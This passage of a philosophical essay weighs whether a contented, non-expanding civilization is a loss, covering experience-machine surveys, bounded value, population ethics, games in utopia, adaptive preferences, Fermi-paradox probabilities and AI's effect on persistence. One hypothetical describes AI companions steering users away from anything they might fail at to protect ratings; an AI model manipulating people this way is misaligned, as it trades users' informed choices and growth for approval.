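| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have entered theirs | 101 people online | 32% |

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives a simpler example. Researchers rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a free swap. Only about 10% accepted, far fewer than one would expect if they were choosing the one they preferred. Nozick asks people to give up everything they know, so their refusal may be poor evidence that they value reality.

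The bias probably explains only part of the refusal. The share favouring reality fell by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the story of Boris. Weijers attributes 12 points to removing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to reducing other distractions. One such distraction is disbelief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Philosophers were no better at accepting those terms in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr.

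De Brigard's own results are less secure. With 24 students in each group, a 54% majority is 13 people against 11, and the 13% who chose prison were three people. The encyclopedia quotes only the prison figure, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. His students would also have lost everyone they knew by leaving the machine. That can change people's answers. In Weijers's 2018 survey, support for reality fell from 58% to 32% once family and friends were no longer there.

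In Rowland's survey, 90% of respondents chose reality, apparently supporting Nozick, but they had no way to say that the two lives were equally good, which the encyclopedia calls a severe flaw. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Even so, the result can't show how much people would give up for reality, because when the two lives are equally happy, the slightest suspicion that reality matters is enough to decide the choice.

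Most people, then, seem to give reality some weight, though many would trade it for enough pleasure or for the company of people they love. This evidence is too weak to refute hedonism, but it doesn't support the title of De Brigard's latest chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), either. The chapter mentions people who find fulfilment in the virtual world Second Life, but they meet other real people there.

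A contented society might not need simulations. In a study that the encyclopedia describes, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful without changing what they perceive. The share of participants who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The gardeners' lives are more like life on the pill than life in the machine.

Status quo bias may also affect how people judge stagnation, since those who debate it today grew up in societies that were growing and that admired ambition. Suppose instead that humanity had lived contentedly on Earth for ten thousand years, and someone proposed that a tenth of the population give up that life to build starships. Anyone who would mourn the end of exploration today but would vote against this plan may value exploration only because they are used to it.

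### Common-sense utopia

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a happy future in more detail, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Science and technology keep advancing, so this society hasn't given up trying, even though it doesn't need to expand.

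MacAskill and Assadi test the intuition that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future. They imagine giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. No future seems good enough to justify that. But if extinction has a value of zero, refusing the gamble implies only that the best future is at most a thousand times better than common-sense utopia. One would also have to refuse the gamble at even odds to show that common-sense utopia achieves at least half of the value possible.

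The theory that fits the intuition is that value has an upper limit. Let $W$ be the total well-being in a future, measured so that common-sense utopia in one star system counts as 1. On an unbounded scale, value is simply $W$. On a bounded scale it rises towards a ceiling, for example

$$V = \tanh\left(\frac{W}{s}\right)$$

where $\tanh$ is a function that climbs steeply at first, then flattens out just below 1, and $s$ sets how much well-being it takes to get near the top. There are roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach.

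| Future | $W$ | Unbounded value | Bounded, $s = 1$ | Bounded, $s = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia in one star system | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.001 |
| The same in two systems | 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| The same in every reachable system | $10^{22}$ | $10^{22}$ | 1 | 1 |

On the unbounded scale, a civilization that stays at home misses almost all the value it could have had. It should risk extinction for any chance above one in $10^{22}$ of filling the reachable universe. If value is bounded and $s$ is 1, it should take the risk only if the chance of success is above 76%. If $s$ is 1,000, a chance just above 0.1% is enough. Bounded value therefore supports staying at home only if the ceiling is low, and the main reason to think it is low is that this matches the intuition that a contented civilization is no disaster.

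MacAskill and Assadi don't think the theory works. If the limit applies to the whole universe, the importance of what humans do depends on how much well-being exists elsewhere, including in alien civilizations. In a very large universe, humanity can move only a tiny distance along the curve, and a short enough piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the bounded scale has much the same practical implications as the unbounded one. A philosopher could avoid this by limiting only the value of the difference that humanity makes.

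Suffering is still a problem for that version. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider applying the scale to good and bad things separately. With $s$ at 1, a civilization that fills every reachable system but has one system's worth of misery scores 1 for the good and loses 0.76 for the bad, which leaves 0.24. A single happy system with almost no suffering scores higher, at nearly 0.76. It is hard to believe that one miserable system cancels three-quarters of the value of ten billion trillion happy ones, though someone who wants humanity to stay small might welcome this result. If there is no limit to how bad suffering can be, as MacAskill and Assadi think likely, even a minuscule risk of a vast hell could outweigh any utopia.

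Even if value has no upper limit, that doesn't make the gardeners' lives bleak. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against assuming that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value must be barren or hollow.

### People who never exist

A simpler defence of a contented civilization is that nobody owes existence to merely possible people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A couple who decide against a third child deprive nobody, because that child never exists. In the same way, a civilization that never settles the Andromeda galaxy does not deprive the people who might have lived there.

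People who hold the total view disagree. They judge a future by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, so they count a happy life that never begins as a loss. They also consider the unused energy of stars wasted, because it could have sustained people. By Bostrom's estimates, a civilization that stayed on Earth would forgo nearly all the lives it could have supported.

The philosopher John Broome identified a problem with neutrality. Suppose that adding a person with a fairly good life is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with a wonderful life. Then the fairly good life must be exactly as good as the wonderful one, which is absurd. A defender can answer that existing and never existing can't be compared in this way. But most people think it is clearly bad to create someone who will be miserable, and the defender has to explain why that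 comparison works.

The total view implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and philosophers haven't agreed on a theory that avoids all such problems. The claim that failing to expand would be a catastrophe relies heavily on the total view or something like it, whereas many people who reject that view would still regard human extinction as terrible.

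### Chosen difficulty

Another objection to contentment concerns achievement and applies however many people there are. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that achievements are valuable partly because they are difficult. If machines can do everything, people will have to seek out difficult things to do.

Bernard Suits thought games are what would make life worth living in a utopia where machines supply every good and have answered every scientific question. He gives this argument to the Grasshopper, the title character of his philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts rules against it because they make golf possible. In Suits's utopia, a man called John Striver wants to work, so he builds houses that nobody needs.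 William Seeker wants to discover truths that the computers already hold, so he avoids looking them up, like someone doing a crossword. Both men take on obstacles they could avoid, so by Suits's definition they are playing games.

The Grasshopper then has a vision that undermines this. The Strivers and Seekers decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually outlaw the computers. After a while everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival. So Suits's utopia ends because people miss being needed, which is the opposite of stagnation caused by comfort.

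John Danaher is more confident about games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomes the end of paid work but worries that automation will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers whether people could keep up by merging with machines, but prefers a "virtual utopia" in which they turn to games and other pursuits with lower stakes. He argues that this would not be life in an experience machine, because the players would really act, acquire skills and deal with one another.

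In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom points out that advanced technology could make leisure as redundant as work. If a pill kept people fit, they would lose one reason to exercise, and parents might wonder why they should look after a child if a robot could do it better. He replies that people could still have great pleasure, rich experiences and activities they valued for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. Some natural purposes might remain too, because a tradition or a friend may require you to do something yourself, such as keeping a promise to visit.

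Chess partly supports this optimism. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and people still devote their lives to the game. But chess players belong to a society in which other work matters, so their enthusiasm is limited evidence about a world where everything resembles chess. Games also can't replace every kind of achievement. A researcher who rediscovers a known cure may show as much skill as the person who first found it, but she doesn't save anyone who would otherwise have died.

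Miller saw video games as a symptom of decline, while Suits saw games as the best thing left to do. They could both be right, because some games take years of practice and others are easy to win. Voluntary challenges can replace necessary effort only for people who take them on. If an AI can always offer something easier and more flattering, people who have the chance to learn the cello may not take it.

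### Where contentment comes from

Bostrom also considers technology that would let people change their own minds directly, so that they never felt bored. This raises a problem for anyone who judges a society by whether its members get what they want, because a society could meet that standard by making people want what they already have.

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people have adjusted to fit their limited options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to poverty and the oppression of women. If satisfaction were all that mattered, making poor people content by lowering their hopes would be as good as improving their lives.

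Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) takes this to an extreme. Nurses give electric shocks to babies who reach for books and flowers, so that the babies grow up disliking both. The adults get what they want, but somebody else chose their wants to keep society stable. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that people will do something similar to themselves and their children, and become highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

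Outside influence alone can't discredit a desire, because everyone's desires depend on their upbringing. A child's ambition, for example, may come from ambitious parents. People can also reduce their desires deliberately, as Stoics and Buddhists try to do, and Elster distinguishes this from the self-deception of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Contentment deserves more respect if people would keep it after learning how they acquired it, and if they know the alternatives and could really pursue them.

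Suppose two towns report equal happiness. In the first, people have tried research and long voyages, most have come back to their gardens, and those who want to leave still can. In the second, AI companions have for generations steered conversation away from anything users might fail at, because failure led to lower ratings. A hedonist would rate the towns equally, and so would someone who counted only people's actual desires. Anyone who cares about informed desires or human capacities has reason to prefer the first town. Asking the second town's residents whether they approve of their lives wouldn't settle the question, particularly if their companions helped them decide.

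## Whether the silent sky is evidence of lost ambition

Whether the galaxy already contains contented civilizations is a factual question, separate from what such civilizations are worth. Some people explain the silence by saying that civilizations turn inward. If they are right, humanity may be about to do what thousands of other species have already done. The astronomer Michael Hart published the main objection to this explanation thirty-one years before Miller wrote his essay.

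### Every civilization, at every time

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. He estimated that a civilization with ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if its colonies paused between voyages. He therefore thought it very unlikely that aliens had not had time to arrive. He also considered explanations based on what aliens choose to do, including the idea that most prefer spiritual contemplation to space travel.

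Hart wrote that contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of a planet around Vega didn't come here in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, so the Vegans might have been keener on travel by 599,000 BC, or by 598,000 BC. Even if they never changed, that wouldn't explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. A social explanation has to hold for every species, at every point in its history after it becomes able to travel. Hart thought an explanation that held 90% of the time would not be enough.

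Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose $N$ civilizations have had the chance to expand, and each independently has a probability $q$ of turning inward for good. The chance that all of them do so is

$$P(\text{silence}) = q^N$$

If there are 1,000 civilizations and each has a 99% chance of turning inward, the chance of silence is about 1 in 23,000. For silence to be as likely as not, each would need a 99.93% chance of turning inward.

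| Civilizations | Chance of silence if $q$ = 90% | If $q$ = 99% | If $q$ = 99.9% | $q$ needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 37% | 99.93% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 0.005% | 99.993% |

Hart's point about time makes the requirement stricter. If 1,000 civilizations each survive for a million years, and each has some chance of regaining its ambition in any given thousand years, the silence could end on any of a million occasions. The silence has at least an even chance of lasting only if the probability on each occasion is below about 1 in 1.4 million.

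The objection is much weaker if civilizations are scarce. If a galaxy has produced only ten, and each has a 99% chance of turning inward, the galaxy will usually stay quiet. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, accepts that almost any social explanation could work for a small number of civilizations, but finds them hardly plausible for a large number of independent ones. He sets the threshold at 100, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

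Hart also complained that no accepted theory in the social sciences predicts that advanced species will stay at home. Humans, the only such species anyone has studied, settled every part of the globe they could. *Social science perspective on the Fermi paradox* reports that the situation has not improved much. More than half of the several dozen known explanations depend on social assumptions, but social scientists have never examined them systematically. Hart concluded that accepting an explanation nobody can test would mean abandoning science. That goes too far, since an untestable explanation may still be true, but the lack of a test is a good reason not to start out with much confidence in it.

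### How cheaply one faction could expand

The formula treats each civilization as making a single decision, but a civilization that had mostly lost interest could still contain a few enthusiasts. How much they could do on their own depends on the resources that expansion requires. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates these for the extreme case of settling every galaxy that humanity could reach.

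Their plan starts with robots on Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels powers machines that mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors and put them in orbit around the Sun. The new collectors send back energy to speed up the mining, so the process grows exponentially and uses up Mercury in about 31 years. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that captures much of the Sun's light.

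The swarm then powers the launch of self-replicating probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. In the design that needs the most energy, a 15-ton probe carries this payload at 80% of the speed of light and uses a fusion rocket to stop. Sending two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies would take six hours of the swarm's entire energy output. If the payload weighed 500 tons, the launch would take about 11,400 years, which is still short by astronomical standards.

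A faction would need far less than this. Launching a single pair of the 15-ton probes would take about $3.6 \times 10^{21}$ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in six years. The swarm would produce that much in about 30 millionths of a second. One successful probe would be enough, because on arrival it could build its own swarm and launch more probes.

Armstrong and Sandberg list several kinds of people who might want to colonize other galaxies. Some might do it for a cause, such as spreading a religion or happy lives across the universe. Criminals and persecuted minorities might want to get away. A government with no use for other galaxies might still send probes to stop these groups from escaping, or to claim the territory before another civilization could. An inward turn would prevent expansion only if it removed all these motives, or left a central power that could stop people from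 acting on them without expanding itself.

If travel between galaxies is easy, more civilizations must also have stayed home to explain the silence. At half the speed of light, probes that left two billion years ago could have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies. If each galaxy had produced just one civilization by then, each civilization would need a 99.99997% chance of turning inward for there to be a 50% chance of silence.

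These figures depend on machinery that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the most vulnerable, because a fast probe can't survive a collision with even a tiny grain. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large grains as they assume, travelling beyond the Milky Way's immediate neighbours would be difficult. Settling the Milky Way itself doesn't depend on those assumptions. Hart calculated that a fusion ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in fuel, including fuel to stop.

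### Causes that every civilization shares

Multiplying probabilities is only correct if civilizations turn inward independently. If they all do so for the same reason, a thousand inward turns may be hardly less likely than one. Let $s$ be the probability that some shared cause stops every civilization. The chance of silence becomes

$$P(\text{silence}) = s + (1 - s)\,q^N$$

If $s$ is 1%, the chance of silence is at least 1%, however many civilizations there are. With 1,000 civilizations and $q$ at 99%, that is more than 200 times the earlier figure.

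Uncertainty about $q$ has a similar effect. Someone who has no idea how strong the tendency is, and treats every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, should put the chance of silence from 1,000 civilizations at

$$\int_0^1 q^{1000}\,dq = \frac{1}{1001}$$

or about 0.1%. That is small, but it is still more than 20 times the result for a fixed 99%. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that $q$ is above 99.5%. Hart's objection therefore doesn't rule out an inward turn, but anyone who proposes one needs a cause that could plausibly reach everyone.

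Physics is the best candidate for explaining the silence. In a recent paper, from December 2025, Corbet argues that if there is a limit to what scientific knowledge makes it possible to build, it should apply to all civilizations whatever their biology. But being unable to build starships is different from losing the ambition to build them. His other proposal, that explorers get bored with finding neighbours like themselves, does involve motivation but is much less likely to be universal. If his 100,000 civilizations act independently, each would need a 99.9993% chance of never sending out self-replicating probes for there to be a 50% chance of silence.

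An outside cause could also affect every civilization. Kent's *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) suggests that natural selection may operate on a cosmic scale, so that species that advertise themselves tend to be wiped out. Armstrong and Sandberg raise the similar possibility that an early civilization filled the region with probes programmed to stop anyone else from expanding. That would take only one decision by one species, so it avoids Hart's objection. However, that species would have been extremely ambitious, and the others might be too.

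Comfort could be a shared cause of the silence if Miller is right that every evolved mind responds to cues that technology can fake. AI might strengthen the pattern, because approval is easier to measure than long-term benefit on any planet, so many species might train machines to please them and end up with similar results. But species with different bodies and social lives would probably differ in how much they enjoyed being pleased and whether they tried to resist, as people on Earth already do.

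For lost ambition to explain the silent sky, the machines would also have to stay at home, since probes can go on gathering energy for people who have stopped striving. An AI whose goal was to keep its people comfortable for as long as possible would eventually need other stars, because their own would die. Pleasing AI is therefore a more convincing explanation for many species ceasing to strive than for none of them spreading.

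### A galaxy that may be empty

The silent sky needs no universal cause if there were never many civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues argue this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, starting with a simplified example. Suppose that nine conditions must all be met before a star produces intelligent life, and that the best estimate of each one's probability is 0.1. Multiplying the nine estimates gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is around $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

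Now suppose we know only that each of the nine probabilities lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average number of civilizations is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies pull it up, and half of the possible galaxies have fewer than about nine. When the researchers used a computer to draw the nine values at random many times, 21.45% of the resulting galaxies were empty. An empty galaxy seemed almost impossible in the first calculation only because it treated nine guesses as known values.

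They then do the same for the Drake equation, replacing each factor with a range that reflects what scientists know.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| New stars per year, $R_*$ | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction with planets, $f_p$ | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system, $n_e$ | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those on which life appears, $f_l$ | from almost 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of those on which intelligence appears, $f_i$ | 0.001 to 1 |
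| Fraction of intelligent species that are detectable, $f_c$ | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable, $L$ | 100 to 10 billion |

Every range except the one for $f_l$ is log-uniform, so each factor of ten is equally likely. A civilization is as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 years as between one billion and ten billion.

The origin of life is by far the most uncertain step. If life begins at a rate $\lambda$ per unit of volume and time, in a volume $V$ of suitable chemicals, over a period $t$, the chance that it appears on a given planet is

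$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

We don't know whether life needed a thin film of concentrated chemicals near a volcanic vent or could have started anywhere in an ocean, and that alone makes $V$ uncertain by a factor of at least $10^{20}$. Nobody knows $\lambda$ even roughly. Sandberg and colleagues centre their estimate on one origin of life per planet, which is generous, but give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This leaves about a 16% chance that life begins on fewer than one suitable planet in $10^{50}$.

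With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. The chance that humanity is alone is about 52% for the galaxy and about 38% for the observable universe. A second calculation, which does not rely on the enormous range for $f_l$, draws each factor at random from other scientists' published estimates and still gives a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

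Those are the odds before anyone looks at the sky. Sandberg and colleagues next work out how various kinds of silence should change them.

| Observation | Chance of being alone in the galaxy | Median $f_l$ | Median $L$ (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 52% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
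| No civilization that uses a whole galaxy's energy | 66% | $4 \times 10^{-19}$ | 900,000 |
| No settlers in this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | $3 \times 10^{-38}$ | 1,000,000 |

Accounting for the absence of settlers lowers the median estimate of the chance that life appears on a suitable planet from 0.64 to about 3 in $10^{38}$, but leaves the median estimate of a civilization's lifetime unchanged. This is because surprising evidence mostly changes the beliefs people were least sure of, and scientists are far less sure about the origin of life than about anything else in the Drake equation. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is probably behind humanity and that the silence gives little reason for pessimism about the future.

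Two of their assumptions limit what we can infer from this about an inward turn. The settlement result depends on how often civilizations arise. It doesn't depend on $L$, because a civilization that settles the galaxy leaves permanent evidence, however long its home world lasts. The median lifetime in the last row therefore couldn't have changed.

The more important assumption concerns $f_c$, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. Sandberg and colleagues set its range at 0.01 to 1, which assumes that at least one intelligent species in a hundred is detectable. If every species turned inward before becoming visible, $f_c$ would be practically zero. Their range excludes that possibility, so their calculation can't count as evidence against it. They acknowledge that there are no clear arguments for the range they chose, and that their conclusion could change if $f_c$ is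 radically uncertain. They also give a formula for "systematic failure", in which all aliens have some reason not to be visible. It has the same form as the formula for a shared cause. They say their conclusions hold unless someone starts with a very strong belief in such a failure.

### What silence does to the odds

This smaller example includes the inward turn again. Suppose someone who has never looked at the sky thinks there is a 50% chance that life is rare, a 49% chance that life is common and at least some civilizations become visible, and a 1% chance that life is common and every civilization turns inward.

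The sky then turns out to be silent. Both rare life and a universal inward turn predict this with near certainty, and the remaining possibility predicts the opposite. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a universal inward turn is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.50 \times 1 + 0.49 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1} \approx 0.02$$

The silence has raised the probability of an inward turn from 1% to about 2%, and the probability of rare life from 50% to about 98%. Rare life is still 50 times as likely as an inward turn, because the silence fits both equally well.

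People who start with different beliefs will get different answers.

| Rare life | Common and visible | Common, but always turns inward | Inward turn after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| 10% | 89% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 98% | 1% | 50% |

The silence should count as strong evidence of lost ambition only for someone already almost certain that life is common. This may be why the explanation appealed to astronomers in the 1960s and 1970s, when estimates of a million civilizations in the galaxy were respectable.

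Even 2% overstates the probability that comfort explains the silence. The 1% assigned to the third possibility also covers every other reason why a common form of life might never become visible, such as early extinction, fear of hostile neighbours and limits on technology. If comfort accounted for a tenth of that 1%, its probability given the silence would be about 0.2%. Comfort would also have to turn every civilization inward, which is a much stronger claim than that it commonly does so. If 1,000 civilizations each had an independent 99% chance of turning inward, at least one would almost certainly have become visible, so the silence rules out that case too.

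### Counting observers

The example leaves out the evidence that humanity exists. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argues that this evidence favours a filter that lies ahead. Her argument uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which weights each possible world in proportion to the number of people in it who you could be, given what you know, on the reasoning that a world with more people in your position had more chances to contain you.

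This can reverse the result of the example. Suppose the world with rare life contains one civilization at humanity's stage, and the world where everyone turns inward contains 1,000. Multiplying each prior probability by the number of civilizations gives

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1{,}000}{0.50 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

so a universal inward turn goes from 2% to 95%. With a million civilizations, it would be 99.995%. The same reasoning undermines *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, where much of the probability lies in worlds with hardly any life. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* agrees with Sandberg and colleagues that the silence alone can't strongly favour a late filter, but notes that SIA gives overwhelming reason to reject a very large early one.

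Hanson accepted Grace's conclusion in a blog post called *Very Bad News*. Grace then tested two rival rules in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone in some reference class, such as all humans. Under full non-indexical conditioning, they consider how likely each world is to contain somebody with exactly their memories. She found that all three rules imply a greater risk of extinction than people otherwise think, although the self-sampling assumption gives different results in some cases. She also notes that the rules are contentious and that at most one of them can be correct.

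*SIA won't doom you*, a reply by someone who had at first endorsed the argument, objects that every argument about the Great Filter depends on time, and that humanity knows roughly how old the galaxy is. In a very young galaxy, for instance, no civilization would have had time to spread, so an empty sky would be no evidence of what happens to civilizations later.

Another reply uses SIA to argue against Grace's conclusion. SIA favours worlds with many people in our position, so it should particularly favour worlds in which a large civilization runs enormous numbers of simulations of its own past. In that case we are probably in one of the simulations, and the civilization running them did not stagnate. Anyone who accepts the 95% figure because of SIA has to explain why they don't accept this conclusion too.

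Many philosophers reject SIA because it makes people certain of too much. Bostrom imagines physicists planning an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who believes in SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Defenders answer that the other rules have worse consequences. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument, which predicts an early end for humanity from the fact that few people have lived so far.

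This dispute matters more to the probability of a late filter than anything astronomers are likely to observe soon, but it matters less to comfort's share of that probability. SIA favours worlds with many civilizations at our stage, whatever happens to them afterwards, so it raises the probabilities of nuclear war, a ceiling on technology and an inward turn by the same factor. If we assigned comfort a tenth of the probability of a late filter before Grace's argument, we should still do so afterwards.

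### Quiet and loud aliens

Hanson later developed a model in which the sky is silent even though some civilizations expand very fast. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines loud aliens as those that spread quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet aliens lack at least one of these features, so a civilization that had turned inward would be quiet.

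The model begins with a puzzle about dates. Suppose that life has to get through $n$ very unlikely steps, one after another, to reach humanity's level. The chance that it succeeds within a time $t$ is then proportional to

$$t^n$$

Doctors see the same pattern in cancer, which typically develops after a cell has acquired six or seven rare mutations. The researchers take $n$ to be about 6, based on the history of life on Earth. A planet that stays habitable for ten times as long then has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Small stars can last for trillions of years, so most civilizations ought to appear in the distant future, and humanity looks surprisingly early.

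If loud aliens will fill the universe fairly soon, no species can evolve in empty space after that, so any species that sees an empty sky must have appeared early. This would explain why humanity appeared so early. In the model, when fitted to the date humanity appeared, loud aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Humans don't see them because they spread at more than half the speed of light, so their settlers arrive not long after their light does. In most places where humans could have seen them, they would already have arrived and prevented humans from evolving. The model predicts that humanity's descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

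An inward turn would affect the ratio $R$ of quiet civilizations to loud ones. Each quiet civilization has one chance in $R$ of becoming loud. Hanson and colleagues use their middle estimate of $n$ to calculate how large $R$ must be for us to expect even one other quiet civilization in various places.

| Where the other civilization would be | $R$ needed |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere that light could have reached us from | over 1,000 |
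| In our galaxy at any time in the past | over 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | over 10 million |

The figures for active civilizations are based on an assumed lifespan of a million years each, and all three are based on the assumption that loud aliens spread at nearly the speed of light. If they spread at half that speed, the required ratios are four to eight times smaller.

Suppose that 99% of civilizations turn inward, so that $R$ is 100. Humanity's odds of expanding would then be terrible. Yet the expected number of other civilizations in the galaxy's entire history would be about 0.01, and our neighbourhood would look exactly as it does. It would be just as quiet if no civilization turned inward, so in this model the silence is almost no evidence about whether civilizations usually lose their ambition.

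In the model, the galaxy can hold even one other active civilization today only if fewer than one in ten million go on to become loud, and humanity's own chances would presumably be similar. Hanson and colleagues note that optimism about finding aliens therefore conflicts with optimism about humanity's future. They also note that SIA favours larger values of $R$, so it would make both contented neighbours and poor prospects for humanity more likely.

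All these numbers depend on loud aliens existing somewhere. If every civilization turned inward, there would be no deadline, and humanity's early date would need another explanation. One possible explanation is that planets around small stars are uninhabitable, because flares strip their atmospheres or because one side always faces the star. In that case, most of the long future that makes humanity look early would never produce civilizations.

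### How much of the sky anyone has searched

The silent sky is informative only if we would have noticed a signal. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that instruments like ours could pick up humanity's ordinary radio emissions from about 60 light-years away, a tiny fraction of the distance across the galaxy. A deliberate, powerful transmission might be detectable from 100 to nearly 5,000 light-years away, but only if a telescope was pointing the right way at the right time. Corbet mentions two studies, from 2010 and 2018, that found searches have covered only a small part of the possible combinations of place, frequency and signal strength.

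This is why finding no signals from 1,000 stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy by only one percentage point. The galaxy could contain thousands of contented civilizations that still use radio at home, and present searches would probably have missed them all. The lack of radio signals is therefore not evidence that aliens have lost interest in talking.

Searches for waste heat can reach much further, because infrared telescopes could detect a civilization in another galaxy if it captured most of that galaxy's starlight. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) made the case for looking, and argued that searches within the Milky Way were also more likely to succeed than Hart had thought. The survey that followed examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight.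 Only a small number were consistent with a civilization using more than 50%. The survey could easily have missed a civilization that used 5% of its galaxy's light, or one that settled every star but used little energy.

Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the oldest observation, Hart's Fact A, that no aliens have settled Earth. This is fairly secure, but it doesn't rule out a small probe in the asteroid belt, or colonists who passed through a billion years ago and left no lasting trace. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a civilization that wanted to stay hidden could occupy the galaxy almost as easily as one that didn't care about being seen.

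### How seriously to take the explanation

Without SIA, the chance that an inward turn of any kind explains the silence is probably no more than a few per cent, and the chance that comfort explains it is well below that. These chances are low mainly because rare life would explain the silence without requiring every faction of every species to behave alike for billions of years. With SIA, a late filter becomes much more likely, but that probability must still be divided among comfort, extinction and physical limits.

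This low probability applies only to every civilization turning inward. If life is rare, very few civilizations have ever faced the temptation, and the silent sky doesn't show how they responded. Comfort might stop nine civilizations in ten, or none. We therefore can't tell from the silence whether the danger to humanity is real.

Biologists could change this conclusion more easily than astronomers who listen for signals. Sandberg and colleagues say it would no longer hold if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the steps that led to humanity to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars with a separate origin would rule out most of the extremely low values for $f_l$. If telescopes then found signs of complex life on many planets around other stars, but there was still no trace of a civilization that had spread, rare life would be a much weaker explanation and lost ambition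 would deserve much more attention.

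## Whether AI help reduces human effort

Studies of people who use AI provide some evidence of how people respond to comfort. Since 2023, researchers have run dozens of randomized trials, mostly with students. They usually give some participants an AI assistant, then take it away and test how well those participants manage alone. This measures skill, but fewer studies measure how hard people try, and hardly any measure what they hope to achieve.

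### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came close to measuring striving by counting how often people gave up. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In two of them, people solved fraction problems, and roughly half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The third experiment did the same with reading comprehension. Pay didn't depend on the answers and anyone could skip a question, so skipping is a reasonable sign that someone had stopped trying.

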